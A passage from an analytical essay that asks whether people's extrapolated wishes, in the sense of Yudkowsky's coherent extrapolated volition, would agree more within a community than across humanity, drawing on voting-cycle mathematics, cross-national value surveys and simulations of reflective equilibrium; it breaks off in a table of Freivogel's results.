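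The smaller group doesn't have to live in one place. Ten thousand like-minded people from every continent might share far more wishes than the 10,000 residents of a town. The proof doesn't apply to this comparison, because neither group contains the other.

Unanimity also becomes unlikely long before a group reaches the size of humanity. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of having some wish, a group of 100 will be unanimous about 90% of the time and a group of 1,000 about 37% of the time. For a group of 10,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000, so even a country as small as Iceland would have almost no chance of unanimity, like the world as a whole.

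Yudkowsky doesn't ask for unanimity, and Arbital refers to what "most existing humans" would want. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) argues that a system in which one participant can block any conclusion is not a consensus system.

### The balance of support

A less strict measure of agreement compares how many people support something with how many oppose it. For example, a world might have ten equally large communities that have to settle two matters, X and Y.

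| Matter | In favour in one community | In favour in each of the other nine | In favour overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Y | 90% | 10% | 18% |

The 18% is the average of one figure of 90% and nine of 10%. A community coheres no better than humanity on X, because its members agree with one another exactly as much as people in general do. It coheres better only on matters like Y, where communities lean in opposite directions.

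Even on Y, agreement is only eight points higher in the community than across humanity, since 90% of the community favors Y and 82% of all people oppose it. The community's advantage is largest when the world's communities fall into two equally large camps. If five communities leaned each way, humanity would be evenly split, while every community would still have 90% on one side.

This holds generally. Let $b$ be the share of a group in favour minus the share against. With ten equal communities, humanity's balance is the average of theirs, and the size of an average can't exceed the average of the sizes:

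$$|b_{\text{humanity}}| \le \frac{|b_1| + |b_2| + \dots + |b_{10}|}{10}$$

For Y, every community has a balance of 80 points in one direction or the other, while humanity as a whole has a balance of 64. For X, every community and humanity as a whole have a balance of 90. The two sides of the formula are equal whenever no two communities lean in opposite directions.

The formula also holds if we divide humanity by month of birth, but people born in March and August presumably lean the same way on nearly everything, so the gap would be tiny. We can therefore use the balance of support, but not unanimity, to distinguish a community from an arbitrary group.

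The formula describes the average community, and a single community can differ greatly from it. Suppose 99% of people in one community favour matter Z, as do 60% in each of nine others of the same size. Overall support is 63.9%, so nine of the ten communities agree slightly less than humanity does. Someone who compared only the first community with humanity would wrongly conclude that communities cohere much better.

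Y also has supporters everywhere. Half live in the community that favours it, and the other half belong to small minorities elsewhere. A worldwide base of these supporters would be unanimous about Y but might agree on little else.

Strength of feeling and indifference can both change these results. Suppose nobody outside the first community cares about Y. Then 9% of humanity is in favour, 1% is against and 90% doesn't mind. Supporters outnumber opponents nine to one both in the community and in the world, so an AI that ignored indifferent people would find the two equally coherent. An AI that required support from a large share of everybody would find 90% support in the community and only 9% in the world. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much active support a wish needs if most people are indifferent to it.

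### Finding a faint common wish

People's wishes can also agree too weakly for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky guesses that many details of individual minds will only add to spread, and that the AI could look for something good enough for the "statistical aggregate of humankind". This approach gives a large base an advantage over a small one.

We can write each person's volition on some matter as a number, positive if the person is for it and negative if against, and divide the number into three parts:

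$$\text{volition} = \text{common part} + \text{community part} + \text{personal part}$$

The common part is the same for everyone. The community part is the same for all members of a community but differs between communities, and the personal part differs from person to person. The community parts average to zero across many communities, as do the personal parts across many people.

Suppose first that there is no community part, the common part is 0.1, and the personal parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 54% of people would then be in favour and 46% against, and the AI could learn almost nothing about the common part from one person's volition. It could learn more from the average of $n$ people's volitions, which has a standard error, or typical distance from the common part, of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

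- With 100 people, the standard error is 0.1, as large as the common part itself. The average has about a 16% chance of falling on the wrong side of zero.
- With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.01. The average is then almost certain to be close to 0.1, ten standard errors above zero.

A larger group therefore makes a faint common wish easier to detect and unanimity harder to reach, but it doesn't make people agree more. The split is still 54 to 46, and many of the 46% are strongly opposed. Yudkowsky wants strong agreement before the AI acts, so detecting a faint common wish would probably not be enough.

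A more homogeneous group has smaller personal parts, which partly makes up for having fewer members. Halving the standard deviation of the personal parts improves accuracy as much as quadrupling the number of people, so a very small group must be much more homogeneous to match a large one. To match the accuracy of eight billion people, 200 Nobel laureates would need personal parts about 6,300 times smaller than everyone else's. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, which proposes the laureates, appeals to the law of large numbers to reject a base of one person, who might be a psychopath, but the same argument supports adding more people beyond the laureates.

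If volitions also have a community part, and it is −0.3 in one community, its members will average about −0.2, given the common part of 0.1. An AI that examined 10,000 of them would conclude with great confidence that people are mildly against something that the world as a whole mildly favours. Examining more members of the same community would only make it more confident. It couldn't tell whether the −0.2 came from a common part of 0.1 and a community part of −0.3, or from a common part of −0.2 and no community part, because every member's volition includes the same sum of the two parts.

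The laureates have this problem too, since they might all come under the influence of one person or ideology, according to the post that proposes them. An AI that extrapolates badly also has it. Its mistakes about different people will mostly cancel out in a large group if they are unrelated. But if it misunderstands something about everyone who speaks Icelandic, that mistake will act like a community part, and adding more Icelandic speakers won't cancel it out.

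Averaging over many communities does help, because their community parts tend to cancel. If the AI examines $n$ people in each of $k$ communities, the personal parts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the community parts one of $\tau$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

Here are the results for 10,000 people, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.3$.

| Communities | People from each | Standard error |
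|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.014 |

When the AI examines people from only one community, the error is three times as large as the common part it is looking for. Drawing them from 100 communities reduces the error to less than a third of the common part, without the AI examining more people.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because communities are not independent. Iceland was under Danish rule for centuries, and Spanish missionaries took the same religion to Mexico and the Philippines. If related communities have similar community parts, 100 of them might produce only as much gain as 20 or 30 unrelated ones.

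This favours a species-wide base only if the AI is looking for what human beings have in common. An AI acting for a single community doesn't need to separate the common part from the community part, since its members want what the two produce together. If the community part is 0.3, the community's average volition is 0.4, and about 66% of its members are in favour, compared with 54% of humanity. But if the community part is −0.1, it cancels the common part, and the community is evenly divided on something that humanity slightly favours.

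Averaged over all communities in this example, the larger side would be about 60%. The community thus has an advantage of about six percentage points, even though differences between communities' averages account for only about 8% of all variation in a value ($0.09/1.09$). Surveys would be needed to measure this between-community share for real values.

### Majorities that go round in circles

A group choosing among three or more options can have a clear majority on every pair and still have no favourite. Suppose three villagers must decide whether to turn a marsh into farmland, a nature reserve or a reservoir.

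| Villager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dóra | Farmland | Reserve | Reservoir |
| Egill | Reserve | Reservoir | Farmland |
| Freyja | Reservoir | Farmland | Reserve |

Dóra and Freyja prefer farmland to the reserve, Dóra and Egill prefer the reserve to the reservoir, and Egill and Freyja prefer the reservoir to farmland. Whichever option the village chooses, two of the three villagers would prefer a different one. Each villager's preferences are consistent, so no one's volition is muddled, but the group as a whole has something very like muddle.

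The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) reproduces his example, in which 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and this example has none. According to *Measuring social consensus*, a group choosing between mutually exclusive options can't have a consensus without a Condorcet winner.

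How often majority cycles occur depends on how similar people's preferences are. If each voter is independently and equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, the chance of a cycle in a very large electorate is about 8.8%. Gehrlein and Lepelley consider this an exaggerated estimate for ordinary elections, because random rankings give no option an advantage and leave every majority narrow.

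They also describe a model in which voters' preferences are related. An urn holds six balls of different colours, one for each ranking. A ball drawn from the urn determines the first voter's ranking, then goes back with another ball of the same colour, and the process repeats for each voter. Each draw makes that ranking more likely for later voters, much as an opinion becomes more common once some people hold it. In this model, the chance of a cycle in a very large electorate falls to 6.25%.

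The size of the group hardly matters in this model once it is larger than a handful of people. For an odd number of voters $n$, Gehrlein and Lepelley give the chance of a cycle as

$$\frac{(n-1)(n+7)}{16(n+2)(n+4)}$$

which is 3.6% for three voters, 6.2% for 101, and practically the same for eight billion. A village would therefore gain almost nothing over humanity by being small. It would have to gain by being alike.

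One kind of likeness is especially effective at preventing cycles. In *The impact of group coherence on the likelihood of voting paradoxes* (2010), Gehrlein and Lepelley count how many people rank each of the three options last and take the lowest count. If it is zero, some option is nobody's last choice, and a cycle is impossible. Suppose no villager ranks the reserve last. Anyone who prefers the reservoir to farmland must then rank farmland last, and so also prefers the reserve to farmland. If a majority prefers the reservoir to farmland, a majority must also prefer the reserve to farmland, so the villagers' cycle cannot occur. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction.

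At the other extreme, each option is the last choice of a third of the voters, as in the example of Dóra, Egill and Freyja. If all combinations of votes that fit this description are equally likely, the chance of a Condorcet winner is only three in four.

People can thus avoid a three-way cycle without agreeing on what is best. They need only one option that nobody considers the worst, and there is always one when everyone condemns the same option. Walzer thinks that condemnations are what people in different cultures most readily share, so humanity might avoid many cycles just as well as a community does. Neighbours who have talked a matter over may be better at finding an option they can all tolerate, but experiments are needed to test this.

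General similarity is less reliable. Gehrlein and Lepelley discuss a measure of how concentrated voters' rankings are on a few of the six possibilities. More concentration generally means fewer cycles, but the relationship weakens as the number of voters becomes very large. Suppose humanity consists of three equal communities, where everyone in the first ranks the options as Dóra does, everyone in the second as Egill does, and everyone in the third as Freyja does. Each community is unanimous and the rankings are highly concentrated, yet humanity has a cycle with a two-thirds majority at every step.

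Combining communities can also remove cycles. Suppose one community prefers A to B and B to C by 20 votes each, and C to A by two. Another prefers A to C and C to B by 20 votes each, and B to A by two. Each has a cycle, but together they prefer A to both B and C by 18 votes. A community always agrees unanimously on at least as much as the larger group that contains it, but either one can have a cycle when the other does not.

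Cycles are rare in political elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in several collections of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls usually had only a few dozen voters, so ties probably explain some of the cases with no winner. The elections mostly took place within a single town, district or state, and nobody has held a comparable vote of all humanity. The elections are therefore good evidence that a community can usually avoid cycles, but not that it avoids them better than humanity as a whole would.

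When a cycle occurs, the method of breaking it often decides the result. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, voters preferred Arab to Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon to Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah to Arab by 15. Worlobah would win under three standard methods, while Arab would win under the method Todd and Volić propose. Of the American and Scottish elections they examined, 16 had no Condorcet winner, and their method chose the same winner as the standard ones in only six of those.

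An AI choosing among possible futures would have far more than three options, which makes a favourite harder to find. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) calculates the chance of finding one when voters rank many options at random. With three voters, the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options halves it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under random rankings, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. A cycle among bad options would do no harm if one good option beat them all. Real preferences also aren't random, since nearly everyone would rank futures in which humanity dies out near the bottom.

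Requiring larger majorities rules out only shorter cycles. Each consistent voter can support at most two of the three steps in a three-way cycle, so the majorities can't all exceed two-thirds. But in a cycle of ten options, a voter can support nine of the ten steps, and every majority can be as large as 90%. An AI that required 90% agreement on each comparison could therefore still end up with cyclic preferences.

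Yudkowsky also considers how strongly people feel, which suggests a way to avoid cycles. If the AI could measure how much each person wants each option and add up the amounts, it could rank the options by their totals, with possible ties but no cycles. In the village, Freyja might care about the reservoir far more than the others care about anything. But the AI would need a common scale to compare her feelings with Dóra's, and Yudkowsky doesn't provide one.

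## How much human values differ between communities today

If only 8% of the variation in people's values is between communities, members of a typical community agree with each other slightly more than people across humanity do. Surveys can show whether 8% is realistic for the values people hold now, which any extrapolation would start from. Researchers have asked people in dozens of countries what matters to them, and some have calculated how much of the variation in the answers is between countries and how much is within them.

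### The between-community share

The between-community share is the fraction of all variation in a value that is due to differences between communities' averages. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation and calculate it from two variances:

$$s = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

$B$ is the variance of the communities' averages, and $W$ is the variance of individuals around the average of their own community.

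Suppose people in three equally large communities rate the importance of religion from 0 to 10. The communities' average ratings are 4, 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. These averages differ from the overall average of 5 by 1, 0 and 1, so $B = (1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Since $W = 2^2 = 4$, the share is $0.67/4.67$, or about 14%. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 31% of people in the least religious community still rate religion above the overall average.

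The share is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much people agree. It would be close to zero if Finns and Tamils were all devoted to their families, but also if both groups were evenly split about income tax. Humanity would cohere as well as any community in the first case, and neither would cohere in the second. A low share counts against the claim that communities cohere better, but to choose between the other two positions we also need to know how much people disagree in total.

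### What surveys find

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how people in different countries rank broad values. They used three sets of data, each of which measured values differently:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries
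- the World Values Survey, with representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries.

They found more agreement than disagreement about values across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values related to autonomy, competence and close relationships. As in the case of the devoted families, people agree on these values both within countries and between them. Only conformity, which includes obeying rules and not upsetting others, looked like a value that members of a culture might share with each other but not with outsiders.

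Surveys can hide differences between countries. A Swede who describes herself as obedient may be comparing herself with other Swedes, and a Nigerian with other Nigerians, so both may give the same answer while behaving differently. Surveys can also show differences that don't exist, because people in some countries are more likely to choose extreme answers. Fischer and Schwartz tested for both problems and ruled them out as explanations for their results.

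Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, covered a much wider range of subjects. They calculated the between-country share for each of 243 questions that 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered in a later round of the World Values Survey. Twenty judges then sorted questions by subject. The average share varied a good deal from one subject to another.

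| Subject | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

On every question, at least half of the variation in answers was among people in the same country. The importance of family hardly varied between countries, while the importance of religion varied a lot. Palikot and colleagues also mention earlier research, much of it on students, in which differences between countries accounted for about 25% to 40% of the variation in religiosity. The figure of about 25% comes from Fischer and Schwartz, who measured the value of being devout.

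The evidence about authority is mixed. Fischer and Schwartz singled out conformity as a value on which cultures may really differ. But Palikot and colleagues found an average share below 10% for the survey's list of qualities people might want in children, which includes obedience.

Some of these shares don't measure values. People in Denmark and Nigeria give different answers about how common corruption is, largely because corruption is more common in Nigeria, but they may dislike it equally. Palikot and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether cultural norms cause the differences they found.

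Translation is another problem. If "respect" means one thing in Osaka and another in Lagos, people could tick the same box on a questionnaire and want different things, as Walzer would expect. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people for concrete examples of values and found that, in most cases, the examples varied more within countries than between them. In a second study, participants could match most of the examples from another country to the right value. This is some reassurance that people understand the questionnaires in similar ways, but someone can recognise an act as respectful without thinking that anyone ought to do it.

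### What a smaller base would remove

Suppose, for illustration, that differences between communities' averages account for 12% of the variance in some value. If the AI extrapolates only one community, it leaves out those differences, so the variance falls by 12% on average. The typical gap between two people is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by about 6% ($\sqrt{0.88} \approx 0.94$). If two people chosen from all of humanity typically differ by 3 points on a ten-point scale, two members of the same community would typically differ by about 2.8.

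We can also work out what a share means for majorities. Suppose humanity is evenly split on some question, which is the case most favourable to the community. If opinions follow bell curves, the average size of the larger side within a community is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

| Between-community share | Reduction in the typical gap | Average larger side in a community |
|---|---|---|
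| 12% (illustrative) | 6% | 61% |
| 26% (religion) | 14% | 67% |
| 31% (sexuality) | 17% | 69% |
| 40% (religiosity in some earlier research) | 23% | 72% |

A community does have an advantage over humanity as a whole, and it looks larger when measured by majorities than by gaps. But Yudkowsky wants strong agreement that strong disagreement does not offset, and a 69% majority with 31% opposed falls well short of that. On the subjects where communities differ most, the typical community would still be badly divided.

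The reductions are averages, and some communities contain much more disagreement than others. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) measured disagreement within a country by how far individuals' answers lie from the country's average. They found that it was rising in some countries and falling in others.

The shares also depend on which countries a survey includes. When Palikot and colleagues added many more Western countries, different questions had high shares, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.60. The calculation treats a country of five million people as one unit, much as it treats India. CEV counts individuals, and India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so the right share for a species-wide base could be somewhat different.

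### Distances between countries and inside them

An average over dozens of countries doesn't show how much particular pairs differ. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured the cultural distance between pairs of countries with a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations. It is in effect the between-community share for those two countries alone, averaged over many survey questions. The distance is 0 if people in both countries answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one country gives one answer and everyone in the other gives the opposite.

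Muthukrishna and colleagues compared answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. Every country they examined had a cultural distance of less than 0.3 from both the United States and China. They take this as a sign that people in different cultures have more in common than not.

But the numbers make the differences look smaller than they are. If two equally large countries are evenly split on a yes-or-no question when their answers are combined, the distance between them is the square of the gap between the shares who say yes. For example, if two-thirds of one country and one-third of the other say yes, the gap is 1/3 and the distance is 1/9, or about 0.11, even though the two countries have opposite majorities. The last column below shows the gap that would produce each distance on such a question.

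| Comparison | Cultural distance | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the United States | 0.01 | 10 points |
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 16 points |
| Regions of China | 0.05 | 22 points |
| Regions of the European Union | 0.09 | 30 points |
| Regions of India | 0.11 | 33 points |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 39 points |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 51 points |

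Americans and Egyptians probably agree closely about family and differ by more than their overall 48 points about religion. The method also ignores some differences in how strongly people feel. Because people in some countries prefer stronger answers, Muthukrishna and colleagues combined "very important" with "rather important", and "strongly agree" with "agree". A country where nearly everyone cares passionately about something therefore looks the same as one where nearly everyone cares somewhat. Strength of feeling matters under Yudkowsky's rule, so communities could differ in ways that affect coherence but don't show up in these distances.

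Distances within countries show that a country is a rough stand-in for a community. On average, two regions of India are further apart (0.11) than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093). Using all of India as the extrapolation base would include a lot of variation that using one Indian region with its own language would exclude. In the United States, narrowing the base from the country to one region would exclude very little.

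A common language is also an unreliable guide to cultural similarity. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared each country's cultural distance from the United States with two measures of how different its language is from English. The correlations were 0.14 and −0.17, and neither was clearly different from zero. Many countries with similar languages are far apart culturally, and some with very different languages are close. But these measures only capture how much languages resemble each other, and people who can talk to each other might be more alike than people whose languages are merely related.

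The choice of unit seems to have less effect on which subjects divide people. Palikot and colleagues repeated their calculations for seven cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns and other residential areas, and the same subjects tended to have high or low shares at every level. If countries differ more on religion than on economics, towns probably do too.

Groups of people with similar values also cross national borders. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, sorted people in 33 European countries by their whole pattern of answers to a values questionnaire. They found six pan-European classes, which differ in how people rank their values and how strongly they prefer some to others. A Pole may therefore be in the same class as someone in Portugal but not in the same class as a neighbor.

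Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) take this idea further in *Endogenous Partitions*. They assume that two people's antagonism grows with the distance between their survey answers, and look for the division of society that minimizes antagonism within groups, ignoring religion, ethnicity and other conventional markers of identity. These groups have the same drawback as a base of Nobel laureates, because the method picks people who agree. But if agreement were the only aim, an AI's builders could probably do better with such groups than with a nation.

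### Small differences that add up

A person's answers to a long questionnaire could often be enough to guess which of two countries they came from, even if people in the two countries overlapped heavily on every question. Suppose 55% of people in one community and 45% in another of the same size answer yes to each of 1,000 questions, and each person's answers are unrelated to one another. A guess about a person's community would be right 55% of the time with one answer, about 84% of the time with 100 answers, and almost always with all 1,000.

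Yet two members of the same community would give the same answer to only about 505 of the 1,000 questions, compared with about 495 for people from different communities. If the AI considers each wish separately, coherence depends on this agreement. Each community is split 55 to 45 on every question, so its members often disagree even though we can tell the communities apart.

The accumulated differences do matter if people have to settle many questions at once. Suppose they must choose between two ways of life, one based on answering yes to 100 of these questions and one based on answering no to all of them, and each person prefers the one that matches more of their own answers. About 84% of one community would choose the first, about 84% of the other would choose the second, and the two communities together would be evenly divided. The between-community share is only 1% for each question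 but about 50% for the choice between ways of life.

Real answers are correlated. Someone who prays every day, for example, is more likely to disapprove of divorce. Each extra question therefore adds less information than in this example, and differences between communities usually accumulate more slowly. Even so, communities could have a much bigger advantage than the shares for single questions suggest when a decision settles many questions at once, as a constitution or a school curriculum does. An AI that kept to a few background rules would avoid many of these decisions.

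In 2023, Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They aimed for a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform that looks for groups of people who vote alike, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports a high degree of consensus on most statements, although Polis also identified two separate opinion groups.

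Some of the consensus was easy to get. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be threatening, and the average participant voted on only 34 statements, about 3% of the total. Anthropic turned the results into 75 principles, some of which could conflict. Under one, the chatbot should choose the response that is "as law abiding as possible", and under another, the one that most respects human autonomy. If a user wants help with something illegal but harmless, people who support both principles could disagree about what the chatbot should do. Only Americans took part, so the exercise doesn't show whether humanity as a whole would have agreed less. It does show that people in one country can approve most of the same statements and still fall into two camps.

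### Values in particular situations

Most of these surveys ask about values in the abstract. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares abstract values with what people would put first in particular situations. Its dataset, Re³Culture, contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

They argue that fitting AI systems to people's values requires working at the level of cultural communities. A single standard for everyone would miss systematic differences between cultures. Tailoring a system to each person would require a lot of data on everyone, and would still be incomplete because the right way to behave often depends on relationships and shared expectations. For example, a man who asks a chatbot how to tell his father he is leaving the family business needs advice that considers what his father and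 relatives will expect, as well as his own wishes.

These are good reasons for a chatbot to know about communities, but they don't require a community's members to agree. Yao and colleagues want a system to match the distribution of judgments in a community, including the differences between its members. A chatbot could do that in a community split 55 to 45, but such a community would have no coherent wishes for an AI to act on.

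Their results are more of a challenge to the survey evidence. Participants' answers to abstract questionnaires poorly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. For example, someone might put tradition before independence when planning a funeral and do the opposite when choosing a career. Priorities were more alike across situations when people came from the same community and the situations concerned the same topic. If that is common, surveys of abstract values may miss some of what communities agree on, as Walzer's account of thick morality would suggest.

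We can't use the dataset to estimate how much they miss, because Yao and colleagues looked for situations that bring out cultural differences. The researchers first used language models to discard questions that different cultures seemed likely to answer similarly. Participants then answered only questions that they themselves rated as important, realistic and culturally distinctive. This is a sensible way to study how cultures differ, but it would exaggerate the share of variation in values generally that lies between communities.

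Yao and colleagues also found that people can reach similar answers from different priorities. People who agree now can therefore disagree after extrapolation. Two sisters may agree to look after their mother at home, one out of duty and the other because she thinks nursing homes are badly run. If extrapolation included learning that a nearby nursing home was excellent, the second sister might change her mind and the first might not.

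Even a perfect survey would measure stated values, and extrapolation could raise or lower the share of variance that lies between communities. Religious values have one of the largest between-community shares, and many religious differences depend on beliefs about God. If more knowledge settled those beliefs, as it might, some of the differences between communities would disappear. The between-community share could instead rise if most disagreement within communities came from ignorance and hasty reasoning. For example, if there were 12 units of variance between communities and 88 within them, and extrapolation removed three-quarters of the variance within communities but none between them, 12 units would remain between communities and 22 within. People would disagree much less overall, but the between-community share would have risen from 12% to about 35%.

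## Whether reflection narrows or widens differences

Reflection could change the between-community share of differences in values even if people never met. Suppose an AI gives a Finn and a Tamil every relevant fact, better reasoning and enough time to make their values consistent, but extrapolates their volitions separately. Philosophers disagree about whether their values would become more similar, and computer models of reflection offer some evidence.

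### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith holds that all such people would come to share at least some desires about how to act in given circumstances. He thinks that if they wouldn't, nobody has reasons of this kind.

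That last claim can't show that people would converge, since someone could accept it and conclude that there are no such reasons. Smith also points out that disagreement about slavery once looked permanent, and most people now condemn it. But wars and laws did much to end slavery, so it is hard to say how much of the change in opinion came from reflection.

Whether reflection narrows differences depends largely on what counts as deliberating correctly. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person's reasons depend on motives the person already has, so two people can reflect well and still end up with different reasons. As Hills explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (2008), Smith accepts most of this account but adds that people should make their desires systematically justifiable. Suppose a woman wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a colleague. A general desire to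 help people in trouble would unify these desires, and it would also apply to strangers on another continent. If rational people have to systematize their desires in this way, reflection might lead people from very different communities to the same few general desires.

Hills denies that rational deliberation requires such tidying. A woman who loves three people and feels nothing for anyone else has made no obvious mistake in reasoning. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says his book wrongly explained how reason can criticise desires for things people want for their own sake, and he looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency. If every ideal agent has certain desires, idealised Finns and Tamils would share them, and a community would have no lasting advantage in coherence on those matters.

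Even then, people might want different outcomes. Smith accepts that a parent has a special reason to look after her own child, and *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) examines how this fits with his claim that ideal desires converge. Two fully rational mothers could agree that any mother should put her own child first, yet each would want her own child to get the last place at a school.

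Sharon Street argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that people can be perfectly consistent without converging. Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics." She argues that one imagined in enough detail makes no mistake by his own values, so more facts and more consistency would give him no reason to change.

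Such people may not exist, but Street's argument doesn't depend on their existence. If she is right, people who reflect well agree only as far as their starting values allow. Whether volitions cohere better within a community than across humanity then depends on whether its members start with more similar values. Evolution gave people everywhere some of the same concerns, such as avoiding pain and protecting their children, while communities add others. The surveys suggest that most differences in starting values are within countries rather than between them, so on Street's view a community's volitions would probably cohere better than humanity's, but not by much.

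David Lewis does not take a position on how many people would agree. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something is to want to want it. "We" means the speaker and people like the speaker, and Lewis leaves open how many people that includes.

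The "we" in Lewis's theory might include all of humanity. If it doesn't, nothing in the theory requires it to be a nation or a religious community. A Finn might share more of her ideal values with some Tamils than with her brother. If "we" means everyone who would value the same things under ideal conditions, its members agree by definition.

Philosophers are a discouraging example for anyone who expects reflection to bring people together. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines a large community that has debated what we can know and how we should live for centuries without settling on answers. Helton argues that this community could be philosophically ideal, whereas one with lasting agreement on such questions would probably be flawed. This is a judgment about good philosophy and doesn't predict what an AI would find by extrapolating people's volitions.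 But the members of the imagined community plausibly would still disagree, even though they share journals, seminars and methods of argument.

### Balancing judgments against principles

*Reflective equilibrium* is the state people reach by adjusting their particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. The political philosopher John Rawls named it, and many philosophers treat seeking it as the standard method in ethics. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this search into a procedure that a computer can carry out.

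Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and the logical links between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences the person accepts. A *theory* is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three things:

- **Account:** how closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- **Systematicity:** how much the theory implies, given how few principles it has.
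- **Faithfulness:** how far the commitments preserve the ones the person started with.

These can conflict, because a simple theory may contradict some of a person's judgments. The total score is therefore a weighted sum,

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

where $A$, $S$ and $F$ are the three scores and the weights add up to one. The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest total with the present commitments, then the commitments that give the highest total with that theory, and continues until neither changes.

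Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes someone who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that you must let five die if saving them requires killing somebody fits the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness to the initial judgments, the person adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Someone who gave more weight to faithfulness might have kept the original judgment and looked for another principle.

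To test whether this kind of reflection brings people's views closer together, Freivogel generated 13,000 random topics of seven sentences each, along with their negations. Two simulated people reflected separately on each topic. They started from different random commitments but used the same logical links and weights. Freivogel then looked at the simulated people who reached a full equilibrium, in which no other combination scored higher and the theory implied exactly what the person accepted.

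People often reached different equilibria. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. Agreement did increase on two less demanding measures. Two people's commitments are *compatible* if all of them could be true together, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. *Similarity* compares two people's commitments sentence by sentence, and counts a contradiction twice as heavily as a sentence on which only one of them takes a side. It runs from 0, if they contradict each other on everything, to 1, if their commitments are identical. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

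This is a modest gain. With seven sentences, two people can lose at most 14 points, so an increase of 0.11 recovers about one and a half points, less than they lose for a single contradiction. Two people who decided every sentence by tossing a coin would average 0.5. The rise in compatibility also came partly from people resolving their own inconsistencies, not from reconciling with each other. Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible if either person's commitments are inconsistent on their own, and reaching equilibrium removes such inconsistencies.

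People who started closer together tended to finish closer together, although reflection increased similarity slightly more for pairs who had started far apart. If neighbours start closer than strangers do, this suggests that reflection would make both kinds of pair agree somewhat more, and that neighbours would keep most of their advantage in agreement. In the random-walk model, by contrast, everyone drifts apart and that advantage shrinks towards zero.

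Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same single outcome | Compatible pairs, before and after | Average similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
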